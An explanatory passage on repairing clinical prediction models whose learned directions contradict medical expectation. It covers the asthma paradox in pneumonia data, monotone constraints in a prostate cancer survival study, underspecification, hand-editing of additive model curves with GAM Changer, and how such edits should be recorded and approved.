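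### Adding a treatment that nobody knows about yet

The missing variables in the kidney model were available before surgery. In the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, the obvious missing variable is intensive care, which may be why asthma looked protective. Adding it may well give asthma the expected sign. But the model is meant to help decide who goes home, and at that point nobody knows whether the patient will later need intensive care.

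The analyst could predict intensive care from the other features and enter the predicted probability into the model. In the invented example where 90% of asthmatics receive intensive care, this brings back the misleading 6.5% risk that the analyst was trying to remove.

A better approach is to fit the model with intensive care as an input and then make every prediction as if the patient will not receive it. The asthmatic's predicted risk is then 20%, which is close to what the doctor wants to know. But if the data include 1,000 asthmatics, only 100 went without intensive care, so the 95% interval around their risk runs from about 12% to 28%.

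These 100 asthmatics may also be unusual. If doctors kept them out of intensive care because their pneumonia was mild, perhaps only 8% of them died. The model would then predict an 8% risk of death for every asthmatic, compared with 10% for other patients, and asthma would still look protective. Adding measurements of severity helps only if they capture what the doctors saw. The repair can therefore fail even when the data include the treatment and the analyst has the right explanation.

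### Constraining a direction: the prostate cancer study

A sign constraint prevents a coefficient from having the unexpected sign. In an ordinary regression where only one sign is wrong, this gives the same model as deleting the feature and refitting, because the best permitted value is zero. In the earlier example of two overlapping features, if A's coefficient cannot be negative, A gets 0 and B gets 0.50. A plain sign constraint therefore has the same drawbacks as removal. HACHI's rule differs because it makes the search try another feature.

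For a risk curve, the equivalent is a monotone constraint, which allows the curve to rise or fall but not both. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested such constraints on data from 85,432 American men diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005. Their XGBoost model used 23 features to predict whether a man would be alive ten years after treatment. It adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, so it is too large to read.

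To see what the model had learned about a feature, the researchers gave every test patient the same value for that feature, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. Over parts of the resulting curves, predicted survival was better with a more advanced tumour or a higher level of prostate-specific antigen.

The researchers asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if the other features stayed the same. This is the right question because it concerns the adjusted association. After discussion with their main clinical collaborator, they chose nine features for which an increase should never raise predicted survival: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, prostate-specific antigen, and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

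Even when a question is well worded, clinicians can answer a different one. One of the stage measures is an overall stage, which doctors derive largely from the other three. The overall stage can hardly rise while the other three stay fixed, so the clinicians' belief about it was probably about the raw association.

With all 68,345 training patients, the AUC was 0.77 both with and without the constraints. The researchers then drew 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 patients, but from 300 upwards the constrained and unconstrained models performed about equally well. In the smallest samples, many effects appear in the wrong direction by chance, and the clinicians' knowledge can make up for some of the lack of data.

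#### Why so many models are equally accurate

The two kinds of model had the same AUC but made different predictions for individual patients. The differences shrank as the training sets grew, but levelled off above zero. Researchers call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the training procedure don't determine a single best model, and many different models do equally well on held-out patients.

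A linear regression with two overlapping features shows how this happens. If every variable has a standard deviation of 1, moving A's coefficient by a and B's by b from their best values lowers the explained variance by

a² + b² + 2 × r_AB × a × b

Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.95, and the best coefficients are −0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. Together they explain 17.2% of the variance. A doctor expects A to be positive, so the analyst changes the coefficients to 0.1 and 0.3. Here a is 0.3 and b is −0.3, and the loss is

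0.09 + 0.09 − 0.171 = 0.009

The new model explains 16.3% and has the sign the doctor wanted. It is nearly as accurate as the original because patients who are high on A are almost always high on B, so the increase in one coefficient offsets the decrease in the other. Only patients who are high on one and low on the other could show which version is right, and there are few of them. Raising both coefficients by 0.3 instead would reduce the amount explained by 0.351, which is more than the original model explained in total.

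A curve's shape is also loosely constrained in ranges with few patients, because it hardly affects overall accuracy there. But Vallon and colleagues found violations in ranges with many patients too, so sparse data can't explain all of them.

A constraint therefore reduces accuracy very little when it changes the model in a way that the data barely test. This is a good reason to let the doctor choose between two equally accurate models, but it isn't evidence that the doctor is right, because another choice would have fit the data almost as well. Models that are equally accurate at one hospital may also differ in accuracy at another, where A and B may overlap less.

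Some constraints make a model perform worse. Vallon and colleagues reversed all nine constraints, so that predicted survival could never fall with age or a more advanced tumour, and the model did significantly worse at every training-set size. They conclude that constraints need reliable medical knowledge. The result supports the nine original directions as a group, but one mistaken constraint among them could easily have gone unnoticed.

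If requiring the expected direction clearly lowers accuracy on held-out patients, the association in the data is strong, and the analyst should look for a reversed label, a treatment effect or a mistaken expectation before constraining the model. If accuracy barely falls, the constraint may be a reasonable choice, but the analyst still doesn't know what caused the odd direction.

#### Could clinicians tell which model was constrained?

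Vallon and colleagues also tested whether clinicians preferred the constrained models. They trained pairs of models on 400 patients each, a size at which the two versions performed about equally well but behaved differently. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients. For each patient, they saw two charts, one per model, showing the five features that most affected the prediction and the direction of each effect. They chose the better prediction without knowing how the models differed.

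They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5 whichever model they chose.

The researchers emphasise a more encouraging result, that clinicians chose the constrained model more often when the two explanations differed more (p = 0.031). Each extra unit of difference multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.34, and the average difference was about 5 units. But clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time on average, so they must have tended to prefer the unconstrained one when the explanations were similar. Ignoring variation between the pairs of models, the regression implies that they chose the constrained model about 34% of the time when the difference was two units below average, and 62% when it was two units above.

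That pattern is strange if the constraints made the predictions visibly more sensible. One possible reason is that a chart for a single patient doesn't show a curve's direction. A clinician can see that a patient's stage lowered predicted survival, but not that a higher stage would have lowered it less. Clinicians need to see the whole curve to check its direction.

### Editing a curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program that lets doctors see the whole curve and redraw it. It works with additive models, where changing one curve doesn't change the others. The user can select part of a curve and flatten it, draw a straight line across it, delete its effect or make it monotone.

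For the last of these, the program finds the monotone curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values with more patients. Suppose four neighbouring age groups have risk scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, with 100, 100, 300 and 100 patients. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the program replaces both with their weighted average:

(100 × 0.5 + 300 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.35

The edited scores are 0.2, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.6.

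A doctor and three researchers used the program on an additive model for the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, with 5,000 of the training patients loaded to measure the effects. They made three edits:

- **Patients over 100.** Predicted risk fell sharply at this age, to the level of someone about 30 years younger. The team raised it to the level of patients slightly under 100. This affected 28 of the 5,000 patients and misclassified two more survivors as deaths, so accuracy fell by 0.0004.
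- **Ages 81 to 87.** The predicted risk of death jumped by 4.89 percentage points between 86 and 87. The team replaced the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87, which raised the risk for the ages in between.
- **Asthma.** The team changed its score from −0.2 to 0, as Weld and Bansal had suggested in 2018, so that asthma no longer lowered the predicted risk.

The team had no proof that people over 100 are at higher risk than the model predicted. Those who live that long may be unusually robust, or the drop in predicted risk may come from a few outliers. The doctors argued that wrongly sending a very old patient home is worse than wrongly admitting one. This judgement about which error does more harm can justify an edit even if the original curve was accurate. The same reasoning could favour the opposite edit for a different decision, such as prostate cancer screening, where Wang and colleagues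 consider false alarms the greater danger.

The asthma edit is harder to assess because the hospital's records describe asthmatics who had hospital care, so they can't show the risk for asthmatics at home. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative and accept that asthmatics may need a score above zero. If the true risk at home is 20%, as in the invented example, a score of zero still leaves the predicted risk far too low.

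The accuracy figures are also a weak safeguard. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an account of the prototype, says that the edit for patients over 100 is likely to help the model generalise to new data, but doesn't test this. An edit that affects 28 patients could be badly wrong without noticeably changing accuracy across 5,000. GAM Changer can measure accuracy for the affected patients alone, which is more informative, but with so few patients one or two errors make a large difference. It also shows who the affected patients are. Most of the very old patients were women, for instance, so any mistake in that edit would mainly affect women.

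Doctors can make lighter edits than a general rule would. In a second project, a doctor used the program on a model that predicted which of 26,564 children would receive treatment for sepsis. To remove bumps in the curve for breathing rate, the doctor chose the monotone tool rather than a straight line, because the tool kept a flat stretch at moderately fast rates. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a chest infection, often breathe that fast without having sepsis, so the flat stretch probably reflected a real pattern.

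### Who should record and approve an edit?

GAM Changer saves each edit with a timestamp and a comment, lets users return to any earlier version, and requires them to confirm every edit before saving the model. A sample comment in the prototype reads "Conservative way to fix the wrong risk score of having asthma". The comment records what the editor believed, but not the evidence, the number of patients affected or what would show that the edit was a mistake.

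The confirmation also offers limited protection, since the person who made the edit can confirm it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the program can't stop someone from adding a harmful bias or manipulating predictions, and they call for guidelines and audits.

Their study of seven data scientists shows why a second opinion is useful. One task was editing a model of loan repayment that gave lower scores to people with hardly any debt. Five of the seven thought the pattern made sense, since these people may have little experience of borrowing. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one to make the curve monotone and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. Another would have consulted finance experts before changing anything, and another kept the pattern. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

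In a hospital, the person who makes an edit should record it at the time, including the old and new curves, the suspected cause, the evidence for it, and the kind of error the edit is meant to avoid. Someone else should approve the edit. A clinician who will be responsible for decisions based on the model can judge whether the medical reason is sound, and a statistician who took no part in the edit can check its effect on the affected patients and on data from another period or hospital. The record should also include rejected edits, so that the approvers know if a team tried six versions of a curve and kept the one that looked best.

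The same applies to changes that don't look like edits. HACHI's sign rule, exclusions and campus weights all changed the final coefficients, arguably more than a redrawn curve would have. Feng and colleagues published the reason for each change and the resulting model, a good example of what such a record can contain.

### Keeping the coefficient

If the doctor's expectation was mistaken, the best repair is to explain the coefficient and leave the model unchanged. For example, the negative coefficient for breakfast carbohydrate could have a note beside it explaining that it corrects the glucose reading for a recent meal. Changing the coefficient to satisfy the doctor would make the predictions worse.

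If a coefficient is right for one use and dangerous for another, one repair is to restrict the model to the first use. An insurer could keep the asthma coefficient for estimating costs, but an emergency department would have to do without the model or withhold scores for asthmatics. Withholding scores protects the patients whom the model is known to misjudge, but not those with a similar problem that nobody has noticed, such as the patients with chronic lung disease in the early Pittsburgh models.

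A restriction on a score's use also works only if people remember it. A score that enters the medical record as "risk of death: 6.5%" looks the same to the doctor planning a discharge as to the analyst estimating costs. Building the limit into the software, so that the score appears only for the intended patients and decisions, is safer than relying on a warning in the documentation.
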